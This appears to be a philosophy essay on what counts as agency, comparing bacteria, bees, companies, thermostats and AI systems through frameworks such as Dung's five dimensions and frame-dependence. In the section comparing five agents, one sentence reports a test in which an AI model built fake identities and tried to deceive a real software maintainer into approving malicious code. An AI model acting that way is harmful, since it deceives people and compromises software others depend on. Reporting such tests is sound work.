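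Of the conditions for agency, a thermostat comes closest to meeting the one that is hardest for a cell to meet. It changes how the heating affects the room by switching the boiler on and off, so we could call it the source of those changes. But it does not make itself an individual, because a factory assembled it and its parts neither produce nor repair one another. It also has no norm of its own. Fulda points out in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that the goals of thermostats and guided missiles come from their design. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees fails to keep the room warm, the people in it get cold but the thermostat is no worse off. Barandiaran and colleagues warn against using a system as a model of agency if the only norms it satisfies come from outside.

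A tornado is a pattern that helps to keep itself going as energy flows through it. Barandiaran grants it a rudimentary identity, even though its edges are vague, and it has a large effect on its surroundings. But when the temperature or pressure changes, the tornado disappears, and it can do nothing to prevent this. Because it does not regulate the conditions it depends on, nothing it does could count as following a norm.

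The three conditions are meant to pick out systems that, like a living cell, regulate the things they depend on to survive. The thermostat regulates temperature, but it does not need that temperature to persist. The storm does not regulate the conditions that sustain it.

### Organisms and their goals

The philosopher of biology Denis Walsh describes agents by how they behave and says little about how they are built. Fulda, who develops his view, explains it in terms of goals, repertoires and affordances. A goal is a state that a system tends to reach and maintain by adjusting to changing conditions. The system's repertoire is the range of things it could do, and its affordances are how its surroundings help or hinder it in reaching its goals. An agent responds to its affordances by doing whatever in its repertoire will lead to the goal.

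Suppose a cheetah is chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle jumped left, the cheetah would turn left, and if the gazelle ran straight on, so would the cheetah. An amoeba hunting a smaller single-celled creature shows much the same pattern, although it has no legs or brain. Fulda concludes that we can explain both hunts the same way, by saying what the goal required in the circumstances.

Walsh thinks that such explanations are as respectable as explanations by mechanism. Just as the same mechanism produces different effects under different starting conditions, the same goal leads to different means in different circumstances. In a passage Barandiaran quotes, Walsh writes that in a goal-directed system "the causes counterfactually depend on the goals". This means that the cheetah would have moved differently if catching the gazelle had required it, not that a future event caused its movements.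 Muscles and nerves still explain how the cheetah turned left, while the goal explains why it turned left rather than right.

Walsh also contrasts organisms with the objects of Newton's physics, which are subject to forces and laws that exist independently of them. Organisms partly create the conditions they respond to. For example, an earthworm changes the soil by burrowing through it, and then lives in the soil it has changed. Walsh therefore wants biologists to treat organisms as participants in evolution rather than as vehicles for genes, as many have done.

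His description of goals is useful because it tells us what to look for in an unfamiliar creature. But it also fits the heat-seeking missile that Davidson discussed, which changes course whenever the aeroplane does. Fulda excludes missiles because engineers gave them their goals, yet nobody could discover that by watching one fly. To exclude them, Walsh needs an account of what makes a goal the system's own, and the three conditions are one attempt to provide it. (Fulda in fact wants to combine the two approaches, because he thinks that each explains something the other cannot.)

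Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, go further and claim that there is "no life without agency". They define agency as the activity by which an organism keeps itself alive and deals with its environment, and they emphasise how much activity this takes. The cells of a resting human being turn over about 1.7 kilograms of ATP, the molecule that supplies them with energy, every hour. They distinguish five levels of agency:

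1. Organismic agency is the work of staying alive, such as running a metabolism and maintaining membranes.
2. Ontogenetic agency is growth and maturation.
3. Directed agency covers reflexes, instincts and other direct responses to the environment, including a bacterium's movement towards food.
4. Directed agency with extended flexibility involves choosing between different ways of reaching a goal, as a hunting lion does.
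5. Agency with a preconceived goal involves planning for a situation that has not yet arisen. A well-fed lion does not plan a hunt for the day after tomorrow, but people make such plans all the time.

Philosophers, they say, have mostly discussed the fifth level, a complaint close to Ferrero's warning about "full-blooded" agency.

The lowest level of the scheme is doubtful. If staying alive already counts as agency, then all life has agency by definition, and no discovery about bacteria or plants could show otherwise. It also becomes harder to say what an organism does not do. Rosslenbroich and colleagues reject the verdict on the kitten because a kitten that could leave but stays where it is warm has in a sense decided to stay. That is a fair point, but they also say that an animal falling off a roof is still acting, citing its emotional reactions as well as its efforts to land well. A cat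 that twists in the air to land on its feet is acting, but that does not make its fall an action.

The philosopher Alvaro Moreno reserves "agency" for the processes through which an organism manages its interactions with its environment, so eating lunch can be an action even though digesting it is not. This is closer to what most people mean by acting than a definition that includes digestion, and it still allows bacteria to be agents.

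### Agency as a way of thinking about adaptation

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol, is more cautious. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) he examines biologists' habit of treating organisms as if they were agents trying to survive and reproduce. A biologist who wonders why a bird lays four eggs and not six may ask what the bird should do if it wanted to raise as many chicks as possible. With six eggs, there might be too little food for all the chicks. The biologist need not believe the bird has thought about this. The reasoning works because natural selection has favoured birds that laid about the right number of eggs.

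Okasha thinks treating an organism as an agent is justified when it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to one overall goal. Usually they do, because the genes in a body mostly depend on that same body to be passed on. But some genes end up in more than half of an animal's sperm or eggs, even when this harms the animal. If such conflicts were common enough within an organism, it would be a mistake to treat it as pursuing a single goal.

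Fulda sets Okasha's approach aside as "purely heuristic", which seems a little unfair. Whether an organism's parts work together is a fact about the organism, so it can be right to think of one organism as an agent and wrong to think of another that way. The approach also deals well with cases that are awkward for views that derive all norms from self-maintenance. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. If the bee's only norm were self-maintenance, stinging would be a serious mistake, but it makes sense as an adaptation because it protects the colony and the bee's relatives in it. Defenders of self-maintenance could reply that the colony is the agent whose survival matters, but they would then have to explain why the bee appears to be the agent that stings.

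However, Okasha's condition does not explain what acting is. A mountain hare's white winter coat helps it to survive, and so does running away from foxes. We can explain both by asking what a hare would want, but only running away is something the hare does. This difference hardly matters to a biologist studying adaptation, but it is central to working out where agency begins.

### A bias towards life?

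Grounding agency in life removes at least one human bias. A bacterium can meet the three conditions without resembling a person in any way that philosophers have usually cared about. Barandiaran and colleagues still draw on the human case. They say that they relied on the ordinary use of words like "action", and two of their examples are a diver and a patient with tremors. But they use the human case only as a starting point for working out what agency requires, and a system must maintain itself to qualify. The five levels depart less from the human model, because they put human planning at the top of the scale. Lyon and Keijzer, by contrast, reject the assumption that the human form of cognition is the most developed one.

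The obvious worry is that this approach replaces a bias towards humans with a bias towards living organisms. Some theorists, including Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, tie the relevant kind of self-maintenance to metabolism. If we read the three conditions that way, no thermostat, robot or computer program is an agent, however flexibly it behaves. A cell that chemists built from scratch would qualify, so the requirement does not exclude everything artificial. But if the only reason for requiring a metabolism were that all the agents we know of have one, the requirement would be no better than requiring agents to talk because the most familiar ones do.

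Defenders of grounding agency in living organisms argue that a system can have norms of its own only if something is at stake for the system itself. A chess program that loses a game has failed by our standards but carries on exactly as before, whereas a cell that fails to take in food falls apart. The philosopher Hans Jonas, an important influence on this tradition, argued that an organism, unlike a stone, exists only as long as it keeps doing what it needs to do. On this view, an organism's successes and failures are its own because its existence depends on them. Similar reasoning leads some of these theorists to deny that language models are agents.

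Fulda objects that many failures do not threaten an animal's existence. A frog that misses a fly has failed to do what it was trying to do, but it will almost certainly live to try again. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer this objection because they do not require every failure to be dangerous. They require only that something is out of balance and that correcting it helps prevent more serious threats later. This explains the case of the frog, which will starve if it misses enough flies, but it works less well for a cat that fails to catch a piece of string.

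A deeper problem is that needing something does not obviously create a norm. A candle flame needs wax to keep burning, but nobody thinks that it ought to melt the wax, or that it has done badly when it goes out. Defenders will say that a cell regulates its own conditions, while a flame, like the storm, does not. That is a real difference in what they do, but both stop existing if things go wrong. When we say that a person's life is at stake, we usually also mean that she cares whether she lives, and we have no reason to think that a bacterium cares. Barandiaran and colleagues write that an agent must "benefit" or "suffer" from what it does, with both words in quotation marks. Taken literally, the words would attribute to bacteria something we know from our own case, but if they are not meant literally, it is less clear why a cell's possible end gives it a norm when a flame's does not.

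Robots make it hard to say what "at stake" requires. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is securing something it needs to keep working. A robot with a flat battery can start again, while a starved mouse cannot, but this doesn't separate robots from all organisms. Tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can dry out, almost completely stop their metabolism, and revive when they get wet. Barandiaran sets robots aside because they need other agents to design them and keep them in existence, but a newborn baby also needs other agents to keep it alive. Probably the best reason for setting robots aside is that a robot's plastic and metal last equally well whether or not it does anything, while a baby's body must constantly rebuild itself. This distinguishes the two, but it concerns how the robot persists, and someone might reasonably ask why that should settle whether it acts.

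Barandiaran and colleagues themselves reject the metabolic restriction. They hold that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary for it. They require a network of processes in which each depends on some of the others and would run down without them. The processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, or habits that keep one another going. A robot that had to exercise its habits to preserve them might then have norms of its own without a metabolism. This wider reading is much less open to the charge of bias but harder to apply, because it is far from obvious how to test whether a robot's habits depend on one another in the right way, whereas a chemist can test whether a cell makes its own membrane.

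## The case for several kinds and degrees of agency

When a robot maintains its own habits, pluralists think we should usually ask which abilities it has, and how much of each, instead of arguing about whether it is an agent. They treat human agency as one profile of abilities among many, and think other beings may match it in some respects but not others.

According to Facal, Jeff Sebo suggested at the Montreal symposium that we stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents and look at whichever capacities matter for a given moral or conceptual question. Clémence Bergerot of Humboldt University in Berlin reached a similar view by considering reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Such a program influences its surroundings and pursues something like a goal, but its designers choose the goal and decide where the program ends and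 its environment begins. Bergerot preferred to say that it has a limited degree of agency.

The advice is useful only if we can say what the abilities are and how to tell who has them.

### Predicting by goals

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to attribute goals without first settling what goes on inside a creature. Suppose you are playing a chess computer and want to predict its next move. You could take the physical stance and calculate what the current in its circuits will do, but that would take far too long. If you knew the program, you could take the design stance and work out how it should respond to this position. Most players take the intentional stance. They assume the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so they expect it to make a good move.

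In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Stephen Stich writes that Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. We can decide this without deciding whether it really has beliefs. The chess computer qualifies, and the heat-seeking missile that Davidson used as a warning arguably does too.

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one, whether a person has a certain belief is a plain fact about her insides, like whether she has a certain virus. On the other, it is more like whether she has style. Dennett wanted to keep something of each. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of the essay, quotes him as calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that we can discern only by adopting the right predictive strategy. A creature's beliefs are therefore not up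 to whoever is watching it. Similarly, the pattern in a knitted sweater is really there, but someone who follows a single strand of wool will miss it.

Dennett lets us take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, so we can say it closes its switch because it "wants" the room to be warmer. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a condition that separates the thermostat from an animal looking for food. The animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells. Saying that these all serve to find food shows what they have in common, which a physiological description is unlikely to do. A thermostat closes the same switch by the same mechanism every time, so a description of the mechanism covers every case. Bennett's condition suits pluralists because it comes in degrees, since we learn more from naming a goal when the ways of pursuing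 it are more varied.

### Three criteria and a river

Dennett's method still uses the vocabulary of belief and desire that people use to explain one another. Floridi and Sanders (2004) avoid it in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, where they call a system an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system responds to a stimulus by changing its state. An autonomous one can also change its state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes. An email filter might meet all three criteria. It sorts messages as they arrive, clears out old ones overnight, and revises its rules when somebody moves a message out of the junk folder.

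Floridi and Sanders add that whether a system meets the criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features someone has chosen to observe. The email filter's user sees it change its rules, but an engineer who reads the code sees one fixed rule for making those changes, so the filter is not adaptable at the engineer's level. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this difference to argue against Floridi and Sanders that a program working from a table it cannot modify may look like a moral agent to its users, but its designers can see how unlike a human it is and remain fully responsible for what it does.

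Animals and organisations can meet the criteria without having free will or mental states. Rivers seem to meet them as well. A river rises when it rains and keeps shifting its course while the flow is steady. It also cuts a deeper channel, which changes how it will respond to the next storm. A river has no goals, but none of the three criteria requires them.

### Five dimensions and three levels

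The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, puts goals first. He describes a system's agency by its place on five dimensions.

The basic one is goal-directedness, which at its lowest level is the tendency to reach and restore certain states. Dung follows Dennett in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict, explain or control what it does. All living things qualify, and so does a chess program, but a pocket calculator does not, because it has no state that it tends to reach and restore. A high level requires the system to represent how good various outcomes would be and which actions lead to them, and to choose accordingly. A system that doesn't do this acts from habit. Psychologists can tell the two apart by training an animal to press a lever for a food and then making the food unattractive. An animal that acts from habit keeps pressing, while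 one that represents the outcome presses less.

Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without anyone intervening. A television lacks it, and so did ChatGPT as Dung described it, since it did nothing until someone typed a prompt. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers or genes supplied. Cats count as highly autonomous because they develop new preferences over their lives.

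Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. A system has none if it merely gives information to a person who then acts. It has a little if it acts under supervision, or only in a virtual environment, and a lot if it acts on the physical world unaided. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have little efficacy, though they score highly on everything else.

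To plan, a system must have learned that an outcome can be worth reaching because of what it makes possible later. Entirely hard-wired behaviour does not count as planning, even if its benefits come much later. Dung expects all mammals to plan at least minimally, and he gives scrub jays as another example.

Intentionality, the last dimension, is acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorsing some and rejecting others. He counts structured information as belief if the system can combine it with different goals and correct it when new evidence arrives, even if it differs from human belief.

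Dung gives no formula for adding up the scores. If system A scores a₁ to a₅ and system B scores b₁ to b₅, then A has more agency than B overall only under this condition:

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i

If one agent plans better than another but is less autonomous, neither has more agency, just as neither of two boxes is bigger in every dimension if one is taller and the other is wider.

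The yes-or-no question partly remains, because Dung thinks that a system without any goal-directedness is not an agent. A thermostat is a borderline case, because saying that its goal is a steady temperature adds little to a description of its switch. We can still argue about such cases, but the answer matters less when a thermostat could get at most the lowest mark on one dimension.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, uses a different list: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, which is the range of tasks and domains that a system can handle. It leaves out acting for reasons, which makes sense for its purpose, since a regulator needs to know whether a system could carry risks from one domain into another, and may not care whether the system can reflect on its reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out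 that a system's profile can change suddenly, for example when developers add memory to it.

Sebo prefers levels. In an early draft, Sebo (2013), in *Can Animals Share Agency?*, distinguished a propositional kind of agency, which only humans have, from a perceptual kind that they share with other animals. At Montreal he described three levels:

1. Minimal agency consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some ability to adapt independently.
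2. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions.
3. Rational agency adds the ability to assess one's own beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons.

Frankfurt's wantons, who have desires but do not care which one they act on, would be at the second level. Sebo uses the levels to sort moral questions. Minimal agency may be all we need to describe a wide range of living things, while the two higher levels are more relevant to moral status and responsibility.

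Sebo's levels are easier to remember than Dung's five-part profile, but each level is supposed to include the one below. Animals may have acquired these abilities in roughly that order, but engineers can build them in any order, so an artificial system might not fit the levels. For example, a chatbot that could examine and revise its reasons, but did nothing until someone wrote to it, would have part of the third level and lack part of the first. Dung avoids this problem by treating his dimensions as independent, except that all of them require goals.

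### Agents made of people

A company has no body or brain of its own, yet the law treats it as something that acts. It can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. The law can adopt such conventions for convenience, so they are only weak evidence that companies are agents. In a 2011 book on group agency, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some groups really are agents.

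Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, sets out List's later version of the argument. List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A company's accounts and market reports can represent how things are, its targets and policies can represent how it would like them to be, and its staff carry out the resulting decisions. List holds that we cannot make sense of what firms, courts and states do unless we treat them as pursuing goals.

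A company can make a decision that most of its members oppose, so we can't always explain what it does by what they want. List and Pettit emphasised cases like the following. Three directors agree that their company should build a factory if, and only if, demand will grow and borrowing will be cheap. Anna expects both. Ben expects demand to grow but borrowing to be expensive, and Carla expects the reverse. Two of the three therefore expect demand to grow, and two expect borrowing to be cheap. If the board votes on each condition and acts on the results, it will build the factory, even though Ben and Carla both think it should not. To predict the company's decision, we need to know its procedure as well as its directors' views.

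The philosopher Peter French made a related argument in 1979 that a company's organisational chart and decision-making rules turn what individuals do into a decision of the company. Manuel Velasquez objected that the actions still originate in the members, whose intentions the company merely carries out and shapes. He argued that only conscious minds literally contain intentions, and that a company has them in an "as-if" sense, by analogy or because the law attributes them to it.

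Directors have plans of their own and cells do not, which weakens the possible reply that a person's actions originate in her cells in much the same way. Velasquez is right that nothing happens in the factory case unless some person votes or signs something. But his argument concerns whether the company has intentions, and a company without them could still pursue a goal for decades, through complete changes of staff. The disagreement is mostly about how the company scores on one of Dung's dimensions.

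### Five agents compared

The table below applies Dung's criteria to five cases. "Low" means a system meets his minimal requirement, "high" means it meets the demanding one, and "medium" means it falls between them. Dung himself gives several of the verdicts on humans and bacteria, while the others are more open to argument.

| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
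|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | High: compares likely outcomes, though often acts from habit | High: starts activities and learns throughout life | High: acts on the physical world unaided | High: can plan decades ahead | High: has beliefs and can reflect on reasons |
| Honeybee | At least low: keeps finding nectar as conditions change | Medium: leaves the hive unprompted and learns which flowers pay, but inherits much of its behaviour | High: forages, builds and stings without human help | Low at most: learns routes to food, but storing honey for winter is largely innate | Probably none: may have simple beliefs, but there is no good evidence that it reflects on reasons |
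| Bacterium | Low: seeks food and avoids harmful substances | Low: moves by itself, mostly in inherited ways | High: feeds and changes its surroundings unaided, on a tiny scale | None known: seeking food need not involve learning what leads to what | None: no sign of beliefs or reflection |
| Company | High: compares options by their expected results | High if staff are part of it: starts projects and learns from failures | High if staff are part of it: builds, buys and sells | High: makes budgets and investments for years ahead | Disputed: can review its policies, but Velasquez allows it only as-if intentions |
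| AI coding agent | At least low: keeps changing the code until it passes the tests | Low: usually waits for a task, then works without step-by-step guidance | Low: edits files and runs programs, but in a virtual environment and often under supervision | Medium: takes steps that are useful only because of later ones | Unclear: can give and revise reasons in words, which may not be what produces its behaviour |

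On these scores, the honeybee has more agency than the bacterium because it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The honeybee and the coding agent cannot be ranked against each other, because the bee scores higher on autonomy and efficacy while the coding agent scores higher on planning.

Dung ranks a bacterium above a coding agent on efficacy, which is odd when a coding agent could delete a hospital's records. His criterion measures how independently a system acts, not how much difference it makes. He also ranks virtual environments below physical ones, which is hard to justify now that people do so much through computers. Fourie describes a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, used computers to create several fake identities and try to get a software maintainer, who was a real person, to approve malicious code.

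### Starting from humans without stopping there

A table like this assumes that we can look for the same ability in a person, a bee and a computer program. Researchers who try often reach a stalemate. *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (Boyle, 2023) gives the example of an experiment in which rats released a trapped companion from a cage, sometimes to their own disadvantage. The experimenters took this as a sign of empathy. Sceptics replied that it would count as empathy only if the rats were responding to the companion's distress and to nothing else about the situation. Defenders answered that humans might fail such a strict test too, since people sometimes hug a friend who would rather not be touched. Both sides then accept the same observations but disagree about what would count as empathy.

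Boyle, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that such disputes can still be about something real. Her argument goes roughly as follows, where C is any capacity that we take humans to have:

1. A natural kind is a category that reflects some real structure in the world, as gold does and kitchen utensils do not. We can recognise one by its usefulness, because a field of science cannot predict and explain its subject as well without it.
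2. To ask whether nonhumans have C is to ask whether one of their capacities belongs to the same natural kind as ours.
3. Nobody who asks this expects the two capacities to be identical. People imagine possible events with the help of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that neither a cuttlefish nor the Go-playing program AlphaGo has. If C had to be just as it is in humans, we would know in advance that the answer was no.
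4. The question must therefore be about a broader kind, whose limits we do not yet know. Boyle calls the human capacity an "investigative kind", a group of things that we presume belong together and use to begin looking for what unites them.
5. The search may find one natural kind, several, or none. Any kind that it finds must include the familiar human cases, or we have changed the subject, but it may turn out to differ from what we first had in mind.

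Different sciences can also set the boundaries of a category differently. Some brown bears on Alaska's ABC islands descend partly from polar bears and can breed with them. A geneticist has reason to count them as polar bears, while an ecologist, who cares about how an animal fits into its surroundings, has reason not to. The two need not contradict each other. Boyle suggests that scientists who disagree about a capacity should first find out which field's question each is trying to answer.

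Boyle's examples are capacities such as empathy and creativity, but her argument also applies to agency. A microbiologist may need a category that includes swimming bacteria, while a lawyer may need one that includes companies and excludes bacteria. A bacterium's swimming and a person's promise to pay a debt may also have nothing of scientific interest in common. In that case, calling both actions would explain neither, and we would do better to study them separately. Boyle's approach treats this as an open question for research.

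### Humans as the only yardstick

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that whether human thinking is a good standard for judging language models depends on how we use it. This answers a critic who might say that we have no other standard, because humans are the only beings that everyone agrees can think with language, and the models learn from text that humans wrote. The paper is mainly about the mistakes of blaming every failure on a lack of ability and of dismissing any method that differs from ours, but the answer applies more widely.

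Millière and Rathkopf accept that we presumably have to begin by comparing models with ourselves, but like Boyle they treat human abilities as a starting point for investigation, not as requirements. They also warn against defining an ability in terms of the mechanism that produces it in humans. If remembering required neurons by definition, we could rule out memory in computers without examining any. They therefore recommend describing abilities by the procedures that carry them out, regardless of what the system is made of.

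This recommendation is less neutral about agency than it may be about arithmetic. Some of those who ground agency in living organisms think that what a system is made of matters to whether it acts. If we set facts about material aside from the start, we rule out their view by definition too. Dung handles this better. He assumes that artificial systems could be agents so that he can compare them, but he allows that research might show agency to require certain materials or a certain origin.

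### Are the dimensions human?

The adult human has the top mark in every column of the table. Adult humans may be the most complete agents we know of, but the result could also come from choosing columns that suit them. Intentionality comes directly from the philosophical tradition that made human reasons central, as Dung acknowledges. Someone who started with plants might have included the ability to grow new organs where they are needed, and someone who started with software might have included the ability to work on a problem as a thousand identical copies. Humans would do badly on both, but few people would conclude that humans are poor agents.

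Dung can defend most of the dimensions on his list against the charge of human-centred bias. Bacteria have goals, autonomy and efficacy, and he took the idea that all organisms pursue goals from theorists who start with life. A dimension's origin also matters little if it helps us explain how systems differ. Temperature, for example, began as what feels hot or cold to human skin, and astronomers now use it to describe stars.

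This supports including the dimensions already listed, but it does not show that none are missing. Dung says that his five dimensions together fully characterise agency, a much stronger claim than that each of them is useful. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality is a plausible sixth dimension. Low scores show that a system lacks certain abilities, but until we have some reason to think the list is complete, we should be slow to conclude that the system has little agency.

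Starting from humans may also limit the search. Suppose ant colonies and slime moulds shared a way of getting things done that people lack. A researcher looking for human abilities might never notice it. Even if she did, she could not call it agency under Boyle's rule that any kind we find must include the human cases.

Millière and Rathkopf are more optimistic. They describe research as a cycle in which learning how a model does something changes how we describe the ability, which then changes what we look for next. Over time, they write, the search can "drift away from its anthropocentric origins" and produce categories suited to machines.

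Research on insight shows that looking for a human ability in animals can at least make researchers less sure how it works in humans. Psychologists thought of insight as a special way of solving problems, with a sudden "aha!" after getting stuck, and they looked for it in animals. In 1985 Robert Epstein argued that associative learning could explain what looked like insight in pigeons, and then explained human behaviour in a classic insight test the same way. Some researchers now think the "aha!" is just a feeling that comes when a problem suddenly gets easier, whatever method solved it.

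That is encouraging, but the search included both pigeons and people from the beginning, so the example doesn't show that researchers would find an ability that humans lack. Giving such an ability a new name would satisfy Boyle's rule, but researchers would have to notice the ability first. The most promising remedy is to run a second search from a different starting point and compare the results. Lyon and Keijzer, for example, start with what organisms need to stay alive.

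### Choosing a frame

The company's scores for autonomy and efficacy depend on whether its employees count as parts of it or as outsiders who do things for it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices of this sort. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions, but treat adapting one's behaviour to a goal as a separate fourth, and argue that applying any of the four requires making a choice first.

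To judge whether a system is an agent, we have to choose a boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. We also have to choose which causes to include when we ask whether a system is the source of its behaviour. Whether a system appears to contain an agent can also depend on which variables we use to describe it.

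We can never tell from behaviour alone what goal a system has, so we have to decide which goals to take seriously. We could say that a rock rolling downhill has the goal of rolling downhill. To put the problem mathematically, as in reinforcement learning, let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and suppose that r(s, a) = 0 for every state and action. Every way of behaving then earns a total reward of zero, so all of them are optimal. We can therefore describe any system as perfectly pursuing this empty goal, whatever it does. To rule out that description, we need some further principle, such as a preference for goals that help us predict behaviour.

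Finally, we have to decide what counts as adapting. Suppose a program always gives the same response to the same input. We can call it adaptive because its output changes with the input, or rigid because its rule stays the same. The user and the engineer disagree about the email filter in much the same way.

Abel and colleagues call these four choices together a reference frame, and conclude that we can measure agency only relative to one. Speed is also relative. A passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and moving fast relative to the track, and both measurements are correct. But physicists can define their frames exactly and convert a speed from one to another, while Abel and colleagues do not yet offer a formal definition of a frame or a proof that agency depends on one.

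They also show only that some systems, perhaps most, count as agents in some frames but not in others. The term "frame-dependent" may suggest that this is true of every system, but that does not follow. An adult human who signs a cheque may count as an agent in every frame that anyone would seriously use, and a rock may not count as one in any of them.

Barandiaran and colleagues could object that, on their account, an agent draws its own boundary. Abel and colleagues require only that there be a boundary, and point out that we could draw it in several places. That is true of the person with the stick, but a cell makes its own membrane whether or not anyone observes it. We can still choose to study the cell together with the fluid around it, but the membrane gives us a reason, independent of our interests, to prefer one boundary.

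Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they say researchers should investigate how to choose well. They suggest that Dennett's stance could become a rule for picking the frame that best predicts or explains. If so, some frames are better than others, and a person can be wrong about which one to use. This helps clarify what a human-centred bias would be. For example, someone who denies that a company acts may have drawn the boundary around individual bodies because that is where they would draw it for people, without noticing that they could have drawn it elsewhere.

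Prediction does not always settle which frame to use. A frame in which a creature pursues a goal and one in which it merely responds to a chemical may both fit all of its observed behaviour. To choose between them, researchers have to find a situation in which the two frames predict different behaviour and observe what the creature does.

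## Explaining behaviour by the wrong model: bacteria, a ciliate and pea roots

A bacterium swimming towards sugar could be pursuing a goal or merely responding to a chemical. Biologists understand this behaviour better than almost any other, down to the individual proteins, but philosophers still disagree about whether it counts as an action.

### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims by rotating several long filaments. While they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a "run". When one or more reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles", which leaves it pointing in a new and largely random direction. Howard Berg built a microscope that could follow a single cell in three dimensions. He and Douglas Brown used it to measure these movements, and reported in 1972 that the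 average run lasted 0.86 seconds, the average tumble lasted 0.14 seconds, and a tumble changed the cell's direction by 68 degrees on average.

The cell cannot choose to point towards food, but its runs last longer when they happen to go that way. Suppose it swims 0.02 millimetres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards food and one second away from it. After one run in each direction, it is 0.01 millimetres closer to the food, or five times its own length.

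For this to work, something in the cell must register whether conditions are improving. The cell is so short that the concentration of a chemical hardly differs between its two ends. In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that *Salmonella*, a related bacterium, instead compares concentrations at different times. They suddenly mixed the cells into a liquid with a higher, uniform concentration of an attractive chemical. Although no direction was better than any other, the cells almost stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming towards food.

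The comparison depends on two chemical processes that run at different speeds. When the attractant binds to receptors on the cell's surface, it quickly quietens an enzyme that promotes tumbling, so the run continues. Other enzymes then attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and this gradually restores normal tumbling. Because the tags take several seconds to catch up, they preserve a record of how much attractant there was a moment ago. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg measured how cells responded to very brief pulses of attractant. They concluded that the cell in effect calculates:

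recent change = (average concentration over the last second) − (average over the three seconds before)

It tumbles less when the result is positive.

### An automaton, a reasoner or an agent

We could explain all this as a mere mechanism, in which the concentration rises, an enzyme slows down and the motors keep turning. Or we could describe the bacterium as a reasoner that wants food, believes that things are getting better and therefore carries on. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, rejects both descriptions. He thinks we feel forced to choose between them only because we assume, in a tradition he traces to Descartes, that agency requires cognition. His argument runs roughly as follows:

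1. If agency requires cognition, a bacterium is either a cognitive agent or a mere automaton.
2. It is not a mere automaton, because its activities are too adaptive.
3. It is not a cognitive agent, because it cannot respond to reasons in the open-ended way that cognitive agents can.
4. Therefore, agency does not require cognition.

Fulda means something more demanding by "cognition" than Lyon and Keijzer do, so he can deny that bacteria have it without contradicting them. A person who learns that her map is out of date can stop trusting it, ask for directions or give up the trip, whereas nothing in *E. coli* could treat the chemical signal as misleading. But the bacterium does respond to its affordances, and Fulda thinks this is enough for agency. He holds that agency comes in degrees, from bacteria at one end to people at the other.

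The second premise is the most open to doubt, because "mere automaton" can mean two things. It can mean something that does the same thing whatever happens, like a musical box, which *E. coli* clearly is not. It can also mean something whose behaviour a mechanism fully explains, which *E. coli* probably is, and many people think we are too. Fulda's premise is plausible in the first sense, but someone who calls bacteria automata usually means the second. So the choice is false for a simpler reason than the one Fulda gives, since a creature can have a mechanism and still be an agent.

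A defender of the standard conception can also reply that a bacterium is an adaptive system that does not act but is not like a musical box either. The biology of runs and tumbles does not refute this. To persuade her, Fulda has to show that we explain more by grouping bacteria with people than by grouping them with thermostats, which also adjust to changing conditions. The three conditions of minimal agency give him one reason to group bacteria with people, since a thermostat does not maintain itself.

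Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as internal control*, agree that not everything goal-directed is an agent. They think that larger structures, which they call fields, guide goal-directed things, as a chemical gradient guides a bacterium by surrounding it. In their view, agency also requires the kind of internal organisation that gives a thing some control over what it does. This is a useful addition to Fulda's account, because *E. coli* contributes a memory of its own. Without that memory, the cell cannot detect the gradient, so the gradient has no effect on its direction.

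### Has natural selection already explained it?

Bacteria that swam straight for longer when conditions improved would have found more food and left more descendants. If that explains why *E. coli* swims as it does, it is unclear what calling the bacterium an agent adds. Desmond and Huneman (2020), in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, ask whether the agency of bacteria and plants is real or only a useful fiction, and whether we could replace explanations that mention it with ones that do not.

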